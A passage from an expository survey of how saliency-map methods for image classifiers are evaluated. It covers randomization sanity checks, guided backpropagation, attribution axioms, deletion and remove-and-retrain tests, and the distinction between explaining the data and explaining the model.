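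Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed, as did guided backpropagation itself. The maps from both failing methods did not change noticeably, however much of the network was random. For a network that Adebayo and colleagues trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights. In a test on images of digits, training on shuffled labels did change the guided backpropagation map, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so it still looked plausible.

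Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave a split result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A row of six pixels shows how this can happen. Let the image be x = (0, 0, 9, 8, 0, 0), with a bright object in the middle, and let the derivatives be (2, −1, 3, −2, 1, 1). Gradient times input gives

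(0, 0, 27, −16, 0, 0)

Now put random numbers in place of the derivatives, say (−1, 2, −2, 3, 1, −2). The map becomes

(0, 0, −18, 24, 0, 0)

Without signs, both maps are bright at the same two pixels and nowhere else, and their rank correlation is 0.92. It cannot be lower for any nonzero random derivatives. With signs, the correlation in this example is −1, and since the opposite signs are equally likely, it averages zero over many draws. The picture of the object comes from multiplying by the image, and the network contributes only the signs and sizes, so a viewer who looks only at where the map is bright will miss the change.

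Convolution can add outlines of its own. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter responds and 0 elsewhere. In an even area the filter responds at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel there gets the same derivative. Across an edge some positions respond and others don't, and the derivative changes. An untrained network of this kind therefore traces the edges of whatever is in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that the same might hold for deep networks.

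### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel had explained the worst failure mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class it is used to explain.

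The reason fits into two dimensions. Let a patch of the image be y = (1, 0), and let the filters point in four directions: (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each filter appears twice, once connected to the class score with weight +1 and once with weight −1. Only the first two directions match the patch, so only those filters are active. The three methods then give different results:

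- The plain gradient adds up the active filters with their weights. Each +1 cancels a −1, and the result is (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights. What remains is (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0), which is the patch again, only brighter.
- The DeconvNet also discards the negative weights but keeps inactive filters, so all four directions contribute and cancel to (0, 0).

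With truly random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise, as Nie and colleagues derived for the gradient and the DeconvNet. Another class would have different weights, but about half would again be positive, so guided backpropagation would reproduce the same patch. Adding a max-pooling layer makes the DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling tends to select the active filters.

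The experiments agreed with the theory. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, where each unit takes input from the whole image rather than a small patch, guided backpropagation produced noise. For smaller images, even 70,000 hidden units could not match a convolutional network with 64 filters. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16, a widely used image network, classified it as "busby" (a fur hat). The gradient map changed greatly, but guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet still produced nearly the same image of a panda.

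Trained weights do make some difference. The convolutional layers of a trained network filter out patches that lack certain patterns, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image and the background fades. This makes the map seem to show that the network focused on the animal. But the filtering is almost the same for every class, and Nie and colleagues found that training the final layers, rather than leaving them random, made little difference. Their result is milder than that of Adebayo and colleagues, who reported no change at all. Guided backpropagation carries some information about a network's early layers, but very little about why the network favored one class over another.

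Part of this was known before 2018. Both Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016) with observing that some of these methods produce nearly the same picture whichever unit they are used to explain. Smilkov and colleagues noticed it too when guided backpropagation did worst in their comparison at separating two objects in one photograph, but they left the reason as an open question. Guided backpropagation still remained in use, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 system that used it to help detect shadows in ultrasound images.

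The lack of a known correct answer can explain why nobody measured the accuracy of saliency maps on photographs. But the randomization test needs no such answer, so its delay until 2018 must have another cause. The test needs a trained network, random numbers and a second backward pass, all of which were available when guided backpropagation appeared in December 2014. More likely, the maps looked so much like explanations that few people thought to check whether the maps depended on the network at all.

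### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted the test's results. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, and ImageNet photographs often show one centred object. If the maps from a random network and a trained network both highlight the digit, they match because there is nothing else to highlight, and a good saliency method could fail the test for that reason alone.

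Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would produce. In one, a digit shares the image with a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object on these tasks, and guided backpropagation's maps differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

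Their evidence is weak because they presented example maps and judged them by eye. The findings can also be reconciled with those of Nie and colleagues. A network trained only on pairs in which baboons never matter can learn to filter baboons out in its early layers, and guided backpropagation will show what remains. Its maps can therefore differ between a trained network and a random one, yet fail to differ between two classes within the same network. So whether guided backpropagation reflects the model depends on the task, but the criticism that it ignores the class remains valid.

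A second dispute was about whether to keep the signs of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues report the same drop in the signed correlation, so the two groups disagree about whether to judge the method by its signed map or by the unsigned one, which people usually look at.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the use of the test for ranking methods. Their first objection is that it rewards noise. One factor in SSIM is

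(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1, and the factor is 1. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of 0, and it drops to 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A "saliency method" that returned fresh random noise every time would thus pass with nearly the best possible score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues confirms this, since two maps of pure noise had an SSIM below 0.001. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in such a comparison.

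The other objection is that randomizing from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, even a random one, so a faithful map must still assign that pixel no importance. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay dominant. A theorem in the paper implies that if one of two equally large groups of units is ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one after the weights above them are randomized. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely affect the output, in which case the map is correct to barely change too.

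Binder and colleagues supported this with a kind of deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. This result calls for caution, partly because at least four of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, which scores poorly in the randomization test. Blurring also removes the most information where the image has edges and texture, so a map that resembles an edge detector may do well without showing what the network's prediction depends on. This second concern is an inference that a comparison with an actual edge detector could settle.

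Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, and they accept the test as a yes-or-no check, but they reject it as a way to rank two methods that both pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise no longer earns credit. It also randomizes from the input upwards. The other revision drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random:

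(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of the scores, which is zero if every pixel has the same score and rises as the scores spread over more values. A positive result means that the map lost structure when the weights did, as it should if the method is faithful.

With the averaging, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation hardly changed, so Binder and colleagues were right that noise had made the gradient look better than it should. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank by only about a tenth, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network, ResNet-18.

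Passing the weight test now carries some of the authority that a good-looking map used to have. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the maps of a new image classifier. Because the maps changed when the weights did, the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because random noise would also have changed. The paper repeats the error in the fourth step of the argument from appearance, but its evidence is a changed map rather than a map that falls on the object.

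### Looking as a first step

Inspecting maps by eye has a reasonable defence. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that people usually know something about the subject and can reject a prediction when they see that its reasons are absurd. For example, a patient's identity number may correlate with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Accuracy would not reveal that, but a list of the features behind a prediction would. Inspection can also expose a faulty saliency method if the viewer changes something, such as the class being explained, and checks how the map changes. In 2017, a visual comparison of maps for two classes in the same photograph revealed guided backpropagation's main weakness.

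Inspection cannot distinguish a faulty model from a faulty map. If a map for "wolf" highlights snow, either the network relies on snow or the method has highlighted the wrong thing, and the picture is the same in both cases. A map that highlights the wolf is just as ambiguous, and it is worse in practice because it gives no one a reason to investigate. Anyone who argues from appearance uses the same picture to judge both the model and the map, which means assuming that the map is faithful in order to judge the model and that the model is sound in order to judge the map.

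In experiments with people, LIME's explanations led most of the students who had trusted Ribeiro and colleagues' snow classifier to stop trusting it. In the same paper, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would generalise better, and improved the newsgroup classifier by changing the features it could use. In each case, though, the explanations pointed at a real fault that a person could recognise, such as snow or a stray header word. No group saw a wrong explanation, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed one.

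The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to that question, and there people reading saliency maps did hardly better than guessing.

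## The missing answer in real models, and what was used in its place

Kim and colleagues could count their readers' mistakes because the captions gave them a known answer. Nobody has such an answer for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and several groups gave this as their reason for not testing saliency maps against the truth. Sundararajan and colleagues described the difficulty most precisely in 2017. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between errors in the network, errors in the saliency method, and results caused by the experimenter's changes to the image.

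### One map with three explanations

One of their photographs shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. The Integrated Gradients map marks pixels on the leaf as well as the butterfly, which looks odd. As with a wolf map that highlights snow, either the network relies on the leaf or the method marks it incorrectly.

To test whether a network used the leaf highlighted by a saliency map, an experimenter might paint the leaf grey and watch the output. If the probability of "cabbage butterfly" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the network may have used the leaf, or the probability may have fallen only because the network wasn't trained on butterflies on flat grey patches. If the probability stays at 0.9, the network may have ignored the leaf, or it may be getting the same clue from greenery elsewhere in the picture. A hand-drawn box around the butterfly doesn't show what the network used either, because it marks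 only where the butterfly is in the photograph.

Other researchers described the obstacle as the same circular problem that Jacovi and Goldberg saw in human judgement, where anyone who could check an explanation would not need it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason there is no ground truth, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation* (2021) calls it a "chicken–egg problem".

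The missing answer was not the only difficulty. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gave three reasons why nobody had compared the methods thoroughly: inventors had defined the problem in slightly different ways, some methods did not work on every type of network, and there was no common benchmark. Researchers could at least have built a benchmark. Samek, Binder and colleagues also believed they were the first to ask how to judge heatmaps objectively, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). If they were right, the missing answer probably held back few people before 2015, because few had looked for it.

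### Why an unknown answer does not make a method untestable

A saliency method is a general procedure, so an experimenter can test it on a network for which the relevant pixels are known. When nobody knows which pixels a network uses, nobody can check a saliency map of that network, but this doesn't explain why the method itself went untested.

People calibrate measuring instruments this way. A doctor doesn't know a patient's temperature before taking it, but can trust a thermometer that someone has checked in water of a known temperature. A thermometer that reads 5 degrees in melting ice is faulty, whatever it reads in a patient's mouth. Likewise, a saliency method that marks an unused feature in a small constructed model is faulty, and its users need a reason to believe the fault disappears in a larger model.

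Hooker and colleagues declared in their paper that there was no known answer, but they used one to check their deletion test. Before applying the test to photographs, they ran it on artificial data with 16 features, of which they had made exactly four informative. They fed it a correct ranking of the features, a random one and a reversed one, using the data to calibrate the test but not the saliency methods.

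The best reply to the calibration argument is that a thermometer works by the same physics in water and in a mouth, whereas a saliency method may work on a constructed function and fail on a large trained network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Every method they studied recovers exactly how a linear model's output responds when a feature changes, but the same methods did about as well as guessing on networks trained to classify images.

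The reply is sound, but it limits only what passing a constructed test can prove. Failing one is still informative, and the obvious remedy is to make the constructed cases more like real use, for instance by planting signals in photographs and training networks of the usual size. The missing answer therefore explains why nobody could check the map of a particular working network, but not why the inventors of image methods so seldom tried them on cases they could check.

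### Axioms in place of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they had found no satisfactory test. An axiom here is a property that any reasonable attribution method should have, and anyone can check it by mathematics without knowing which pixels a network uses. Three of their axioms did most of the work:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score.
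- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, the method must give them the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

Completeness implies sensitivity, since if only one feature differs, that feature must account for the whole change. The plain gradient violates sensitivity wherever the output has levelled off, and so do guided backpropagation and the DeConvNet. LRP and DeepLIFT get around the flat regions, but at the cost of implementation invariance. Two small networks show how this happens:

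f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g are the same function, since both output x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In f, the value entering the last ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so the standard version of DeepLIFT halves every contribution and returns (1.5, −0.5). In g, the value entering the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, as does the output, so DeepLIFT halves nothing and returns (2, −1). Integrated Gradients returns (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's result depends on where the network subtracts the 1, even though this doesn't affect the output.

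Axioms can thus expose a real fault in a method. They are much less able to show that a method is right, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues makes clear. The model is

F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂)

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients moves along the straight line (t, 3t), where x₁ is always the smaller value. Only x₁ affects the output on this path, so x₁ gets all the credit and the scores are (1, 0).

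Economists developed the Shapley method to share costs among the participants in a project. It changes the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. If x₁ goes up first, the minimum stays at 0 and rises to 1 only when x₂ follows, so x₂ gets the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets the credit, so the average is (½, ½).

Both answers satisfy the three axioms and fit the model, but they fit different questions. At (1, 3), a small change in x₂ has no effect, which favours (1, 0), while setting either feature back to 0 removes the whole output, which favours an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

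### Is Integrated Gradients the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that adding a few more axioms rules out every method except Integrated Gradients. Path methods add up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores) and the rule that an unused feature scores zero. They also claimed that the only path method that preserves symmetry is Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight path. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.

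*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reviews counterexamples that mathematicians later found to both claims. The first claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem, but the functions in that field differ too much from neural networks for the theorem to transfer directly. The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values, so it doesn't constrain a method when the values differ.

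Such a method is easy to construct for two features. It follows the straight line from baseline to input if the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Otherwise, it changes x₁ first and x₂ second. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), raising x₁ leaves the output unchanged, and raising x₂ then increases it to 1. The scores are therefore (0, 1), whereas Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). The method still satisfies every axiom in the original argument.

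Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding axioms. One, affine scale invariance, requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This excludes the invented method. If x₂ is measured in units three times as large, the input becomes (1, 1), the method takes the straight path, and all the credit moves from x₂ to x₁.

The repaired theorems single out Integrated Gradients, but each needs an assumption that a user could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that one of these assumptions, which they took from the division of investment returns, seems less natural for machine learning, and they doubt that any single best method exists. Integrated Gradients can also be undefined. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the derivatives don't exist at any point on the straight path between the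 two.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a method that satisfies its axioms may fail to answer the questions people use it to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems do not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

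Their question is how the output behaves when one feature changes a little. For example, a bank's customer may want to know whether a higher credit score would help a loan application, or a hospital whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. The main theorem fixes an input, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value. For any behaviour of the output within the interval, and for any number, there is a model with exactly that behaviour for which the feature's score is that number.

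The idea fits into a model with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models:

A(x) = |2x − 1|, B(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|, C(x) = 1

A, B and C each give the same output at x = 0 as at x = 1, so a complete method must give x a score of zero in all three. Yet at x = 1, slightly increasing x would raise the output of A, lower the output of B and leave the output of C unchanged. The zero scores don't show this difference, but the gradients of 2, −2 and 0 do.

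Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test in which a user sees the score and must decide between two kinds of behaviour. In the worst case, the user's rate of correct detections can't exceed their rate of false alarms, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires that the baseline reach outside the small interval and that the class of models include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks easily meet the second condition.

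Since this is a worst-case result, complete and linear methods may still do well on the networks that training actually produces. In all three models, the score of zero correctly describes the difference between the baseline and the input. The mistake is using that score to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from a study of clinical trials, which concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

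Two further results suggest that the worst case is not a rare exception. For a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent in either direction, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result calls for some caution because the experiment varied single pixels, while people usually read a saliency map by its regions.

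In this experiment, Bilodeau and colleagues had a known answer for ordinary trained networks because they had narrowed the question to one they could settle by running the network repeatedly. Checking one pixel takes few runs, but a reliable check on a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 by their estimate, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The experiment still weakens the claim that a real model has no known answer. The answer was missing partly because researchers had not agreed on a definition of importance.

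### Pixel flipping

Deletion tests were a more practical substitute. The inventors of LRP had tried one in 2015 by flipping single black-and-white pixels, hence the name pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs that September. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their heatmap scores, and replaced them one after another with random colours, starting with the highest. After each step they recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted. Their measure is the average fall over L steps:

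(1/(L+1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. If the scores for one heatmap are 10, 6, 3 and 1, the drops from the starting score are 0, 4, 7 and 9, which average 5. If the scores for another are 10, 9, 7 and 6, the average drop is 2, so the first heatmap is better.

The five researchers ran 100 steps, which destroyed 15.7 per cent of each image, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP did best on all three, the DeConvNet came second and the gradient map last. All five had helped to invent LRP, but the procedure doesn't use LRP's formulas, and they included a random order of squares for comparison. They also argued that a heatmap need not match human intuition or cover the object.

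Another of their measures again depended on how the heatmaps looked. They reasoned that a good heatmap marks only the relevant regions, so they compared image file sizes. LRP's files were the smallest, although a blank heatmap's file would have been even smaller.

The gradient's result shows how hard the scores are to interpret. On photographs from the SUN397 collection, deleting squares in the gradient's order hurt the network less than deleting them at random. On photographs from MIT Places, which the same network had been trained on, the gradient's order at first did more damage than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggested that the network behaves erratically on images unlike its training data, and that the gradient reflects this. The network would then be at least partly responsible for the gradient's poor result. But they also filled the deleted squares with coloured noise,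 which is unlike any network's training data, so the order of deletion could have affected the scores for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the squares.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that deleting pixels may lower the network's score only because the network has never seen such an image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills each gap by inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours into the hole. This makes the deletions less visible to people, but nobody can be sure that the filled images resemble those the network was trained on. With inpainting, Integrated Gradients caused by far the steepest fall in the score at the start, but the fall then levelled off, so the method's rank depends on how much of the image the experimenter deletes.

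### Remove and retrain

In June 2018 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on the damaged images, so that it could get used to the damage. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average colour. Make separate versions with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
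4. Train a new network from scratch on each version.
5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the test images of the same version, and average over five training runs.

If accuracy falls sharply, the method has found pixels with information that the new network can't replace. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and an edge filter. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, the bird photographs of Birdsnap and the food photographs of Food-101. They tested 18 variants of the saliency methods, which required 540 altered datasets.

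Retraining made a large difference even when pixels were ranked at random. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. More than four fifths of the fall therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, and the rest from lost information. This confirms the objection to pixel flipping, at least when so many pixels are replaced.

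The saliency methods did badly. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after replacing 90 per cent of the pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy means a better method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
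| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Integrated Gradients had supposedly picked out the most important 90 per cent of each bird photograph, yet a network could learn to name the species from the remaining tenth almost as well as from the whole picture. Ordinary SmoothGrad, applied to the gradient, did even worse on Birdsnap, leaving an accuracy of 65.0 per cent. The two successful methods, which the table also applies to the gradient, differ from it only slightly. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores in each noisy map before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead of their mean.

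Hooker and colleagues wrote that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of deletion, but their figures contain small exceptions. At 10 per cent deletion, guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking on all three datasets. More importantly, they ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as unimportant and stayed in the image. When they squared the scores first, all three methods did slightly better than random. "About as good as random" is therefore a fairer summary than "worse than random".

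Other groups found similar results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. According to *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that Integrated Gradients does poorly in this test even though it satisfies sensitivity and completeness. The two substitutes for a known answer thus gave conflicting results for one of the best-known methods, and neither could show which was wrong. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The 2019 paper needed 120 training runs for eight methods, so it left out ImageNet.

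### The reward for blurred maps

The result of a comparison with random rankings depends on how the random pixels are chosen. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted 90 per cent of each image in another collection of bird photographs. The retrained network was right 62 per cent of the time when they deleted scattered pixels at random, but only 5 per cent of the time when they deleted a single, randomly placed rectangle of the same area. Neither choice uses any information about a network, yet the rectangle would look like an excellent saliency method. Scattered deletion leaves a few pixels of every part of the bird, and a network can work out the rest from those.

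This suggests that the test rewards maps whose bright areas form solid patches. Song and colleagues checked by blurring finished maps. Let X be the image, A its map, Z the network and saliency method behind the map, and k a blurring filter. Since the filter sees only the map, information theory guarantees that

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy across methods. ROAD, a variant of the test that Rong and colleagues had designed to remove other biases, favoured blurred maps just as strongly.

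SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may owe part of their success to the shape of the area they delete. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, and they left the reason for later research. The two methods may still be good, because a method that correctly found a bird would also delete a patch. But we can't tell from their low accuracies how much of their advantage comes from the network and how much from the shape of the deleted area.

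Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, still call the true explanation unknown and say that researchers often build substitute measures on intuition. They borrow a check from psychological testing, which treats each image as a rater and tests whether the raters rank the saliency methods in the same order. A measure that fails this check is useless for choosing a method. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not enough. For example, a measure that favoured blurred maps on every image would pass easily.

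### The retrained network is a different model

Retraining removes one source of confusion but creates another, because the network tested after retraining is not the one that the maps explain. Suppose that the cancer network uses only the printed timestamp, although the timestamp and the lung each predict the diagnosis with 95 per cent accuracy. A correct map marks the timestamp. When the timestamp is removed, the retrained network learns to use the lung and again reaches 95 per cent, so the correct map appears to have found nothing. A wrong map that marks the lung gets the same result, because the retrained network can use the timestamp.

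Deletion without retraining would have distinguished the two maps. Erasing the timestamp would have reduced the original network's accuracy to chance, while erasing the lung would have had no effect, provided that the blanked-out region did not itself disrupt the network. The drawback of this test is that it uses images unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining on the altered images removes that problem, but the network being tested is then no longer the one the maps were meant to explain.

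Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing a different model. They argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the network didn't use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. If the information is duplicated, accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy is removed. They excluded models that ignore some inputs by design, such as very small decision trees, but considered the test valid for deep networks, which allow every input to contribute.

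The defence is weakest for deep networks, where the test matters most. A deep network can use every input, but training may still lead it to depend on one clue and neglect another, as in the timestamp example. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that a new network could not find elsewhere, but not that the original network had been using them.

The same problem affects the artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues calibrated their test. They generated the 16 features as

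x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label is whether z is positive, η is a strong noise shared by all the features, and ε is a weak noise separate for each. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain anything about z. The reversed ranking puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, deleting those twelve quickly ruined the model's accuracy, and Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that simple deletion can reward a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to disappear.

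But their linear model does use the other twelve features. The least-squares weight of feature i is proportional to

aᵢ − c·dᵢ, where c = (a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01)

For the twelve features, aᵢ is zero but the weight, −c·dᵢ, is not. The model uses these features to subtract the shared noise, just as the two-input model of Kindermans and colleagues used its second input. Deleting them brings the noise back and the predictions fail, so simple deletion correctly showed that the original model depended on them. The retrained model performed well without them because it had learned to cancel the noise using the remaining four.

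## Explaining the data and explaining the model

An "important" feature can be one that carries information about the label or one that the model relies on. Hooker and colleagues' twelve noise features mattered to the original model but carried no information about the label. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko separated the two senses in 2008 and noted that a correct explanation of a wrong model is wrong about the underlying problem.

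The data question is whether feature Xⱼ and the target Y are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing Xⱼ changes the probabilities of Y. Answering it doesn't require a model. The model question is whether a particular trained model uses the feature. It does if changing only that feature can change the model's output, which we can check without knowing the target.

For a network that detects cancer, the answers can combine in four ways:

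| | Related to the diagnosis | Unrelated to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses it | A timestamp that the network has learned to rely on | A feature with which the network cancels noise |
| The network ignores it | The lung, if the network relies only on the timestamp | A white border on randomly chosen images |

A map of the model should mark the top row, while a map of the data should mark the left column. The two maps differ on the noise-cancelling feature and the lung.

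### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that a person wears two sensors. Sensor 1 picks up a brain signal s, which is either +1 or −1, mixed with the heartbeat d. Sensor 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best model for recovering s computes x₁ − x₂, which is always right. When s = 1 and d = 3, the sensors read 4 and 3. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives

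(4 × 1, 3 × (−1)) = (4, −3)

The scores add up to the output, 1. They describe the model correctly, because x₂ does contribute −3 (setting it to zero would raise the output to 4).

The same scores are misleading as a description of the data. A heartbeat of 3 is equally likely whether s is +1 or −1, so x₂ alone doesn't help in guessing s, yet its score makes it look like strong evidence against +1. If the heartbeat is −3, the sensors read −2 and −3, and the scores become (−2, 3). Now the only sensor that picks up the signal seems to count against the right answer, and the other seems to support it.

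Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

### The warning from brain imaging

The example of the two sensors and the heartbeat comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, whose paper *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* appeared online on 15 November 2013. They considered two kinds of user. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where in the brain a signal originates, which is a question about the data. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only needs to extract the signal accurately, and any weights that do so are good enough. Neuroscientists commonly trained classifiers, which suit the engineer's purpose, and then read the weights as if they showed where the signal originated.

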